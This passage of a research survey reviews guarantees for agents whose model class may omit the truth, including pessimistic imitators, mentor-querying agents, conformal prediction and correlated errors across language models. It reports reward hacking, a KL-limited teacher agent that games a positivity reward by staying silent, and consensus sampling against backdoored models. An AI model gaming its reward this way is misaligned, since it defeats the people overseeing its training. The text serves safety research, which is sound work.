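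But some unprecedented harms come from actions that look familiar. Use 501 of the machine looks like use 500, so an agent that is pessimistic only about recognizable novelty has no reason to avoid it. Six faults may be acceptable before the agent detects the problem if each one only spoils a batch of parts, but neither method helps in time if a single fault kills the operator. An extremely pessimistic agent could avoid use 501 because its number is easy to describe, but it would avoid many harmless uses for the same reason.

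Harm can also go unrecorded, like the effects of the factory's fumes in the earlier example. A monitor will never detect an error in the agent's beliefs about those effects, however often the harm occurs. Pessimism helps only if the model class includes models in which the fumes are harmful.

I think the reply works for failures that are visible and survivable, and for dangers that begin with an action the agent can recognize as new. For a fatal failure in familiar circumstances, the agent needs information from outside its own history, such as an engineer's inspection of the worn part.

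## Guarantees that replace realizability with another assumption

A test can show an agent that its models are wrong, but the agent still needs some basis for acting. Several methods have guarantees that don't require a complete and correct model of the environment. They assume instead, for example, that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, or that future tasks resemble past ones. Most of these assumptions are easier to defend than realizability, but some still require a model class to contain the truth about something narrower than the whole environment.

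### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a mentor in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent has no prior or posterior over environments. It sees the full state of the world, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and may never see the same state twice.

Their main assumption, local generalization, is about copying the mentor. Let $m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $Q_{s,a}$ be the distribution of the next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $u$,

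$$d\big(Q_{s,m(s)},\; Q_{s,m(u)}\big) \le L \cdot |s-u|,$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and $|s-u|$ is the distance between the states. If a mentor brakes 30 meters from an obstacle, for instance, an agent 31 meters away can brake too and get nearly the result that the mentor's own choice would have given.

The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension $d$. For yes-or-no rules, $d$ is the largest number of situations in which the rules can produce every combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than $x$ meters", with one rule for each $x$, has a VC dimension of 1. The next state must also not be too predictable, meaning that no set of states can ever be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under some fixed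 distribution. The theorem doesn't need this last condition if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of size.

Under these assumptions, the agent's regret over $T$ steps and its number of queries both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor and constants. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and acts separately. An agent that ruins the plant on the first day therefore has high regret forever. The Golden Handcuffs regret bound doesn't count that loss.

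The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state within a distance of $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to train the predictor. Following a wrong prediction that passes the distance check adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the probability of a catastrophe. The predictor makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes, again ignoring logarithms, so the total added probability is at most about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.

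However, the guarantee weakens sharply as the dimension grows. Reducing the average regret per step by a factor of ten takes a run about 10,000 times as long in one dimension, a million times in two, and $10^{22}$ times in ten, because the agent needs advice from every region of the space. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's delegative agent can outperform its adviser in a world with finitely many states.

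The guarantee still needs a form of realizability, because the mentor's policy must be in the class. But the familiarity check doesn't depend on the class. Whatever the predictor suggests, the agent acts alone only when it can copy something the mentor did nearby, so each such action adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The class affects the proof's bound on total risk. If the best policy in the class is wrong about the mentor at 1% of steps, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound grows instead of shrinking.

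Local generalization fails for the machine that wears out after 500 uses. If the state records the number of uses, uses 500 and 501 are neighbors. A mentor who knows about the part would stop at use 501, but an agent that copies at use 501 what the mentor did at use 500 has a 50% chance of causing a fault. The designer could encode the states so that these two are far apart, but would first have to know about the part. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, and say that a good encoding would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. They also cite a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even when the class of mentor policies has a finite VC dimension.

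### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, replaces each world-model with a set of possible environments. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. An ordinary hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the remaining bits, which may follow no computable pattern, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all processes that make every other bit 0.

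In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a closed convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The model is true if the actual distribution always lies in this set. Within the set, the environment can change from step to step, and can even react to the agent's past behavior in the most harmful way. The value of a model is the best worst-case reward,

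$$V_M = \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

The assumption is that at least one model in the class is true. For classes that are learnable in this sense, the agent's average reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to $V_M$ or exceeds it. If several models are true, this holds for the one with the highest value.

Suppose each use of a machine earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, while doing the job by hand always earns 0.6. Model A requires the machine's probability of working to be at least 0.9 on every use, while model B allows any probability. If the true probability drifts between 0.9 and 0.99 with the weather, every model with a constant probability is false, but A is true and guarantees an average approaching at least 0.9. If the machine wears out, A becomes false, and B, which is still true, guarantees only 0.6.

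The learning algorithm resembles the betting tests of the previous section. Each model has a bettor, and the algorithm chooses its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true model tends to profit when the forecast is outside that model's set. Its wealth can't exceed the total, so the forecasts have to stay close to the set most of the time. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate the reward. With 1,000 models, the sum of squared forecast errors (measured by Hellinger distance between distributions) is below 12.3 with 99% probability, however long the agent runs. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of models, as it does for a Bayesian mixture. The agent then chooses actions that either earn nearly the best value or provide evidence about which models are wrong.

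Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, grows no faster than $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten steps, ten states and four actions, this bound becomes better than the trivial one after about 400,000 episodes.

Each episode starts afresh, so the result doesn't cover permanent mistakes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of traps, and calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak."

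Appel and Kosoy also don't claim that their algorithms are computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which the set of actions and the set of outcomes are both balls and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. But the paper also shows that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

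The agent also gives up some reward by preparing for the worst. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bet with Omega, an opponent who is very good at predicting people. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each as likely to have the answer yes as no. The player can bet on the answer, winning \$1.10 if right and losing \$1 if wrong. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to the player's errors expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But the player gets at least one of the two questions wrong three quarters of the time, and Omega can then pick a question the player gets wrong. The player then loses 47.5 cents per round on average. A player whose hypothesis is a set that includes every way of picking the question refuses to bet. This player avoids the loss but misses the 5 cents when the choice is random. A Bayesian could also avoid the loss with a hypothesis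 about how Omega chooses, but a player who uses the set doesn't need to know how Omega's predictions work.

### How far sets of environments relax the assumption

Adding a model that allows everything makes the infra-Bayesian assumption true automatically, but the guarantee is then only the reward that the agent could secure without knowing anything. The designer therefore has to ask whether a true model is specific enough to be useful, instead of whether some model is exactly right. This is an improvement because an engineer can often defend a claim like "it fails at most 10% of the time" without knowing the failure rate or what changes it.

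The improvement is smaller for dangers that nobody has thought of. If every informative model leaves out corrosion, the sets exclude the accident just as single models would. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also shows that a regret bound implies little about environments outside the class. Suppose the class contains only environments where each observation depends on the latest action, with fixed probabilities. An algorithm could choose a bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switch to the good action once the pattern breaks. The pattern is very unlikely to last in any environment in the class, so the regret is tiny. If the observations always alternate, however, the algorithm chooses the bad action forever. The example uses ordinary hypotheses, but a class of sets has the same weakness if every set makes the alternating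 pattern very unlikely.

### When a program stops predicting

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply sets of distributions to the universal model class. Some programs in this class stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The agent's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance, represented by the set of all distributions that spread the missing probability over possible continuations. A generalized average called the Choquet integral then gives the lowest expected utility in the set.

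They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function and analyze how hard the values are to compute. They don't prove a bound on regret or harm.

One of their examples shows how much the worst case depends on the rewards that the designer considers possible. Rewards at step $t$ are multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If there is no reward after the end, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, however, the worst continuation after the end still earns 1 at each step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a version of their own agent that uses the same integral with a worst reward of $-L$, which makes the agent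 avoid such risks.

Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance doesn't by itself justify expecting the worst. The method also helps only where programs stop predicting. If every program confidently predicts that the worn machine will work, no probability is missing, so the method gives the agent no reason for caution.

### Learners that can say "I don't know"

In the KWIK framework ("knows what it knows"), which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, a learner must either predict accurately or abstain and then see the answer. The original version assumes realizability. With $N$ deterministic hypotheses, the learner can predict whenever all remaining hypotheses agree and abstain otherwise. The answer after each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most $N-1$ times. Some classes force it to abstain that often, such as one where each hypothesis outputs 1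 on a different single input and 0 on all others.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in 2010 that allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions. For 1,000 yes-or-no hypotheses, the limit is 999 abstentions with no mistakes allowed. With one mistake allowed, the learner can go with the majority whenever the minority is small enough to handle by abstaining if the majority turns out to be wrong, and a direct calculation gives at most 43 abstentions. With two mistakes allowed, it gives at most 16. This result still assumes that one hypothesis is perfect.

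Szita and Szepesvári dropped the realizability assumption in 2011. They assumed instead that some hypothesis is within a known distance $D$ of the truth on every input, and they required each prediction the learner makes to be accurate to within a fixed multiple of $D$ plus a small tolerance. They proved that such a learner can still be the basis of an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but that learning can be much slower.

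Suppose every hypothesis is a constant, the best constant is within $D$ of every answer, and every answer so far has been 5. The best constant could then be anything from $5-D$ to $5+D$, so the next answer could be anything from $5-2D$ to $5+2D$. A learner that guarantees an error below $2D$ must therefore abstain forever.

Second, suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and each hypothesis is a weighted sum of those numbers. If one hypothesis is perfect, 100 abstentions are enough. If the best hypothesis is only accurate to within $D$, a learner whose errors must be at most $3D$ may have to abstain on more than 100,000 inputs. This is because 100 dimensions have room for that many nearly perpendicular inputs, and approximate answers on the earlier ones reveal little about the next.

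For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) studied the case where the best hypothesis makes a limited number of mistakes. The learner must then be allowed at least as many, because otherwise an opponent can use up the learner's allowance while the best hypothesis could still make another mistake. Any later prediction could be wrong, so the learner has to abstain forever. If a single mistake is fatal, letting the learner abstain therefore doesn't remove the need for a perfect hypothesis.

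The assumption about $D$ also fails for the worn-out machine. The model with a 1% fault rate is exactly right for 500 uses and then wrong by 49 percentage points. A designer who set $D$ at half a percentage point would get confident but wrong predictions from use 501 on. Setting $D$ at 49 points would keep the assumption true but make the predictions useless.

### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

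Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't require any model to be correct. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same examples is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable.

Suppose a robot has 99 past tasks with known correct actions, and the designer scores each task by how unlikely the correct action was under the robot's model. If these tasks and the next one are exchangeable, the next correct action's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. For the next task, the robot forms a set of every action that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest old score. This set contains the correct action at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is very inaccurate,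 but the sets would then be large.

KnowNo (Ren and colleagues, 2023), an early system for robots that ask for help, applied this method to a language model that plans a robot's actions. For example, if the instruction is to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. If the conformal set contains one action, the robot takes it, and if it contains more, the robot asks a person. As long as the person picks the right action, the robot's success rate is at least the chosen level. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences.

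Liang and colleagues (2024) reduced unnecessary questions by adding a library of worked examples that helps the planner judge when an instruction is ambiguous. Other successors weaken the exchangeability assumption. Gibbs and Candès showed in 2021 that a system can keep its miss rate close to a target by making its prediction sets larger after each miss and smaller after each success. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, the actual miss rate over 10,000 steps is within one percentage point of the target for any sequence of data, even an adversarial one. ConformalDAgger (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar rule to robots that learn from an expert, and the robot asks for help more often when the expert's behavior changes.

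These guarantees only cover averages. If 5% of tasks involve a stove, a robot with 95% coverage could be wrong about every one of them. Exchangeability also fails when the robot's own actions lead to new kinds of tasks, and when a part wears out, so data from the first 500 uses of a machine don't justify any confidence about use 501. The adaptive rule would enlarge the sets after a few faults, which is soon enough only if those faults are survivable.

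### Asking the same question twice

A model may give an answer a probability of 50% because the answer is really random or because the model hasn't learned enough to predict it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and gives it the first answer before it predicts the second. If the first answer improves the prediction, the model was missing something about the question.

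Let $p_x$ be the true probability of a yes to question $x$. Over all the questions to which the model gives the same forecast,

$$P(\text{yes, yes}) - P(\text{yes})^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p_x).$$

If the model is well calibrated for pairs, it can estimate this variance from its own predictions, and the variance equals the mean squared error of its forecasts of $p_x$. If the variance is 0.0001, for example, the true probability is within 0.045 of the forecast for at least 95% of these questions.

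This partly overcomes the difficulty, described in the first section, of telling fair coin tosses from randomly fixed labels. Asking for each label twice makes it easy, because fixed labels always agree, while 20 pairs of coin tosses would all agree only about once in a million tries.

Two answers per question are only enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities. If the variance is 0.01 and the forecast is 50%, half the questions might have a true probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.6. Or 96% of the questions might have a true probability of 0.5, while the other 4% have a certain answer that the model doesn't know. Four answers per question would distinguish these cases. Ahdritz and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to any number of answers. They guarantee that the model's estimate of the real randomness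 is correct on average over all inputs with the same prediction. The guarantee assumes no particular form for the data distribution, but new questions must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Getting repeated answers takes more queries and is sometimes impossible. An agent can ask several mentors about the same situation, but it can't open the hot valve twice from the same history. The answers also have to be independent. Suppose the labels are fixed, but the second annotator sees the first answer and deliberately gives the opposite one half the time. The pairs then look like coin tosses, and the model's estimate of how much it has left to learn is wrongly zero.

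### Comparison with the realizable guarantees

The first three rows of the table describe guarantees from earlier sections. Of the alternatives, only conformal prediction and paired answers do not require any hypothesis to be true, and neither limits the probability of a single catastrophe in an unfamiliar situation.

| Method | What must be true in the class | Other main assumption | Promise | Main price |
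|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | A world-model, exact until the first dangerous event | The class includes a switch to zero reward | Probably never the first to cause the event | Pessimism grows with $1/w$ |
| Imitator of Cohen and colleagues | The demonstrator's exact policy | Nothing reacts to the record of queries | Events that are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely | Bound on queries grows at least like $1/w^4$ |
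| Golden Handcuffs, performance | The environment, or a grain of truth | True rewards are never negative | Average shortfall from the best mentor goes to zero | Very large constants |
| Asking in unfamiliar states | The mentor's policy | Local generalization | Matches the mentor despite permanent mistakes | Very slow in high dimensions |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | One partial description | Fresh rounds or episodes | Average reward approaches at least the worst-case value | Pessimistic target, hard computation |
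| Abstaining with imperfect hypotheses | One hypothesis within $D$ everywhere | $D$ is known | Every prediction is accurate to within a multiple of $D$ | Possibly endless abstention |
| Conformal prediction | Nothing | Exchangeable data | The set contains the right answer at a chosen rate | Protects only on average |
| Paired answers | Nothing | Independent answers, unchanged distribution | Estimates the model's own ignorance on average | Several answers per question |

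## What experiments with neural agents show

Researchers have built parts of pessimistic and deferring agents with neural networks, but apparently not a complete agent of either kind. Experiments show that networks often make the same mistakes, which weakens any rule that has the agent ask for help when its models disagree. The experiments don't show how much of the problem comes from a model class that omits the truth, because none varies the class while keeping everything else fixed.

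### What a practical agent replaces

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator both need an exact posterior over a huge class of hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also uses an exact posterior to test its guardrails on the exploding bandit, and leaves practical versions as an open problem. Building such an agent from neural networks requires three substitutions, each of which breaks a step of the proofs.

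| In the proofs | In practice | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|
| A top set with every model above a weight limit | A few trained or sampled networks | The true model is probably in the set |
| Weights from Bayes' rule | A learned or approximate posterior | The true model's inverse weight is a supermartingale |
| Asking with the leftover probability | Asking when a score passes a threshold | Lasting disagreement leads to questions that settle it |

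A small ensemble differs greatly from a top set. In the travel agency experiment, a model with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight halved one of the imitator's probabilities. A sample of ten models from the posterior would include that model at most about once in 400,000 tries.

With an approximate posterior, the true model can lose weight for reasons unrelated to the data, such as the sharpening in cold posteriors. Doob's inequality then doesn't bound the probability that the true model drops out of the set.

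*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) lists several deferral rules for language-model agents. Under some, the agent asks when its confidence is below a threshold. Others weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden of asking, and others use calibrated prediction sets, as KnowNo does. Suppose the predictions of an imitator's two models differ enough to leave 9% of the probability unassigned at every step. The original imitator would ask on 9% of steps and soon learn which model is better. An imitator that asks only when the unassigned probability exceeds 10% would never ask, so it would never learn which model is better.

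### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers who train a language model with rewards commonly penalize its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The base model stands in for the people who wrote the text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty may not control a capable agent if the base model is a Bayesian imitator.

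Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but an uncertain imitator assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, even though the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence from the imitator of only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats.

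Their main theorem concerns an imitator with a universal model class, just after some simple event $E$ first happens. For each model of the person, the class also contains a copy that makes the same predictions until $E$ and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The person's earlier behavior is not evidence against these copies, because they predicted it equally well. If the change takes $n$ bits to describe, the copies have roughly $2^{-n}$ of the posterior. The agent can therefore switch to the high-reward policy and follow it for any length of time with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $n$ bits, or $0.69n$ nats. For a 30-bit change, this is about 21 nats.

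The description must specify the reward function, the event, and a number that the program needs to search for the policy. The number is the hardest of these to interpret, but the theorem allows any target value below the maximum, so the program's designer can choose a target that makes the number simple.

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem uses similar copies, which switch to zero reward after $E$. A pessimistic agent becomes cautious because it treats these copies as possible, but here the same openness to alternatives lets a reward-seeking agent do things that the person never would.

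More training data barely helps, because the bound depends on the amount of data only through the complexity of $E$, and some simple events have not happened even after a very long history. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

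This failure can occur even when the person's true policy is in the class, so misspecification isn't its cause. It occurs only if policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous and the agent is capable enough to find one.

Limiting total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence would be worse. With a limit slightly above 1%, the agent could take a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the base policy were the trusted person's own policy. A limit on the divergence at least rules out anything the base policy never does.

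### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues then looked for this effect in a language model. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's. After each student reply, another network rated how positive the reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent could not diverge too far from a base policy, which was the same Mixtral model.

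The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a limit on total divergence per conversation, set at either 10 or 20 nats. They ran four experiments with the 10-nat limit and three with the 20-nat limit, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

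With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

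When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Total divergence therefore seems to matter more than the average per token.

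A divergence limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model, Mixtral, would do in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, as the agent did. If they are right, the agent's divergence from real teachers exceeded 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral did not.

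The experiment shows that an agent can, with little penalty, push a base model into simple behavior that a person would avoid. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. It also doesn't test realizability. Mixtral might overestimate the probability of silence because it approximates the posterior badly, or because the data would leave even a careful learner just as unsure. Its training text could also contain transcripts with blank lines, in which case some probability of silence would be correct.

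### The pessimistic version

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability in its top set. If the person's true policy $\mu$ is in the set, then the pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than $\mu$ does. For any policy $\pi$,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \ge D(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

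so an agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. It can't do anything that the person would never do. In exchange, it sometimes has to ask for help.

This proof depends on realizability. If the person would never press the button but every model in the top set assigns pressing it a probability of at least 1%, the penalty for pressing it again is at most 4.6 nats.

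Cohen, Bengio and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator, because nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently enough for practical use. They were reluctant to recommend an ensemble where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the data. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen still listed computable approximations of their agent as future work. No neural version of the pessimistic imitator seems to have appeared since.

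The closest method that researchers have built may be consensus sampling. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models, of which they hope at least $s$ are safe. The algorithm draws an output $y$ from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities for } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities for } y}.$$

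It abstains after rejecting $R$ outputs in a row. Under any definition of "unsafe", the probability that it produces an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average probability for the $s$ safest models.

With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, this is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to a fixed set of models. It would abstain 30% of the time with the first section's two models of left and right turns. Raising $R$ to 2 would reduce this to 9% but double the bound on risk.

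The guarantee replaces realizability with the assumption that some of the models are safe. The algorithm is useful only if those models often assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may rarely do this. They tested the algorithm on synthetic distributions and image generation. The algorithm may protect against a backdoor planted in one model, but it is less useful against prompts that make many models misbehave in the same way.

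Applying the imitator's rule to each token separately would cause a similar problem. If 1% of the probability were left over at every token, the imitator would finish only 0.7% of 500-token replies without asking for help.

### Pessimism about rewards

Researchers have also applied pessimism to neural networks through reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Reward hacking means exploiting answers that the reward model overrates. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, Coste and colleagues addressed it by maximizing the lowest score given by any of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Using the lowest score can correct an overrated answer only if at least one of the models scores it low.

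*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single reward model to be pessimistic. At each step, a language model writes up to 128 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Training lowers the predicted reward of the kept answers relative to ordinary ones, while keeping the predictions consistent with the human comparisons.

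The experiments tested the method on summarizing text, using networks with a billion weights. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the agent's summary to a human's.

| Reward model | With a divergence penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism therefore almost completely replaced the penalty, but its best result was only slightly better than the ordinary method's. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the next best method scored 95.0%.

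Xu and colleagues also prove that their method performs nearly as well as any competing policy that the data cover, if the true reward function is in the class. The experiments don't test that assumption, but they show that pessimism can limit the damage from errors in a learned reward when the prompts resemble the training data. The agent has no mentor and never asks for help, so the results provide little evidence about deferral.

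More pessimism isn't always better for a network. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the amount of pessimism matters less than its pattern. If the best policy treats mirror-image situations alike, for example, a network may generalize badly from pessimistic estimates that treat them differently. This can happen even if the network can represent the right answer.

### When networks make the same mistake

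An agent that defers when its models disagree can't detect an error that they all share. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%.

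Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. They compared the models' answers with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when they answered directly, and 9.1% with one type of probe. The improvement came almost entirely from better accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Disagreement revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

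Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so no test of the answers alone can distinguish their shared error from correct agreement.

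Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one about 82% of the time on familiar datasets and about 65% of the time on new ones (chance is 50%). The detector did no better with both models' internal activity than with the better single model's, so a more accurate model may be more useful than a second model.

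Shared errors also appear in larger comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

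Pairwise comparisons aren't enough to work out how often a whole ensemble fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. This was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations, although 17 failures are too few for a precise estimate. The models might also have given different wrong answers, in which case a deferring agent would still have asked its mentor.

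In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A pessimistic agent that asked for help whenever any two of the models disagreed would have given a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, though it might have asked very often.

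Shared errors can have causes other than misspecification. Models may have learned the same false claim from the same websites, and an exact Bayesian with the truth in its class could believe that claim too. Models may also lack the same information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, but part of that correlation may be unavoidable, because every forecaster is wrong about an event that nobody could foresee. None of these studies isolates the errors that misspecification causes.

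### Agents that ask for help

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether language-model agents ask a person when a database or programming task is ambiguous. Agents often failed to notice the ambiguity or to act on it. Training with a reward for asking well reduced these failures, and the improvement carried over between database and programming tasks in both directions. The trained agents also completed more tasks.

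This is encouraging evidence that a network can learn when to ask, but it concerns the deferral rule rather than realizability. The agent in these tasks could in principle notice that information is missing, while an agent with a wrong model class may face a task that looks complete and familiar, as at use 501 of the worn-out machine. There seems to be no comparable 2026 test of whether language-model agents ask for help when conditions change in ways their training didn't cover.

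### An experiment to separate the causes

A small world where the exact posterior is computable would let researchers distinguish the effects of a wrong model class from those of a poor approximation or a badly chosen threshold. The travel agency experiment would suit this purpose if it had one client and three times of day, with the demonstrator's probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of the four features depending on the time instead of the client. A model class that includes the time would have 531,441 models, as in the original experiment, while one that ignores it would have only 81 and exclude the true model. Experimenters can restrict neural networks in the same way by leaving the time out of their inputs.

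Suppose the demonstrator always recommends a Michelin-starred restaurant in the afternoon, but does so only two times in three in the morning. If the exact imitator can't see the time, the morning data rule out every model that always recommends a starred restaurant. The imitator then settles on a probability of 2/3 and, without asking the demonstrator, recommends a restaurant without a star in a third of its afternoon recommendations.

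The experiment would compare the exact top set, ten models drawn from the exact posterior, and ten trained networks. Each would run with and without the clock, and would ask either with the leftover probability or above a threshold, which makes 12 conditions. Experimenters would count how often the agent does something that the demonstrator never would, and compare the two deferral rules at the same number of questions. The causes would then show up differently:

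- If the exact top set fails only without the clock, the wrong model class is to blame.
- If ten draws from the posterior fail with the clock but the exact top set doesn't, the ensemble is too small.
- If only the trained networks fail with the clock, their training approximates the posterior badly.
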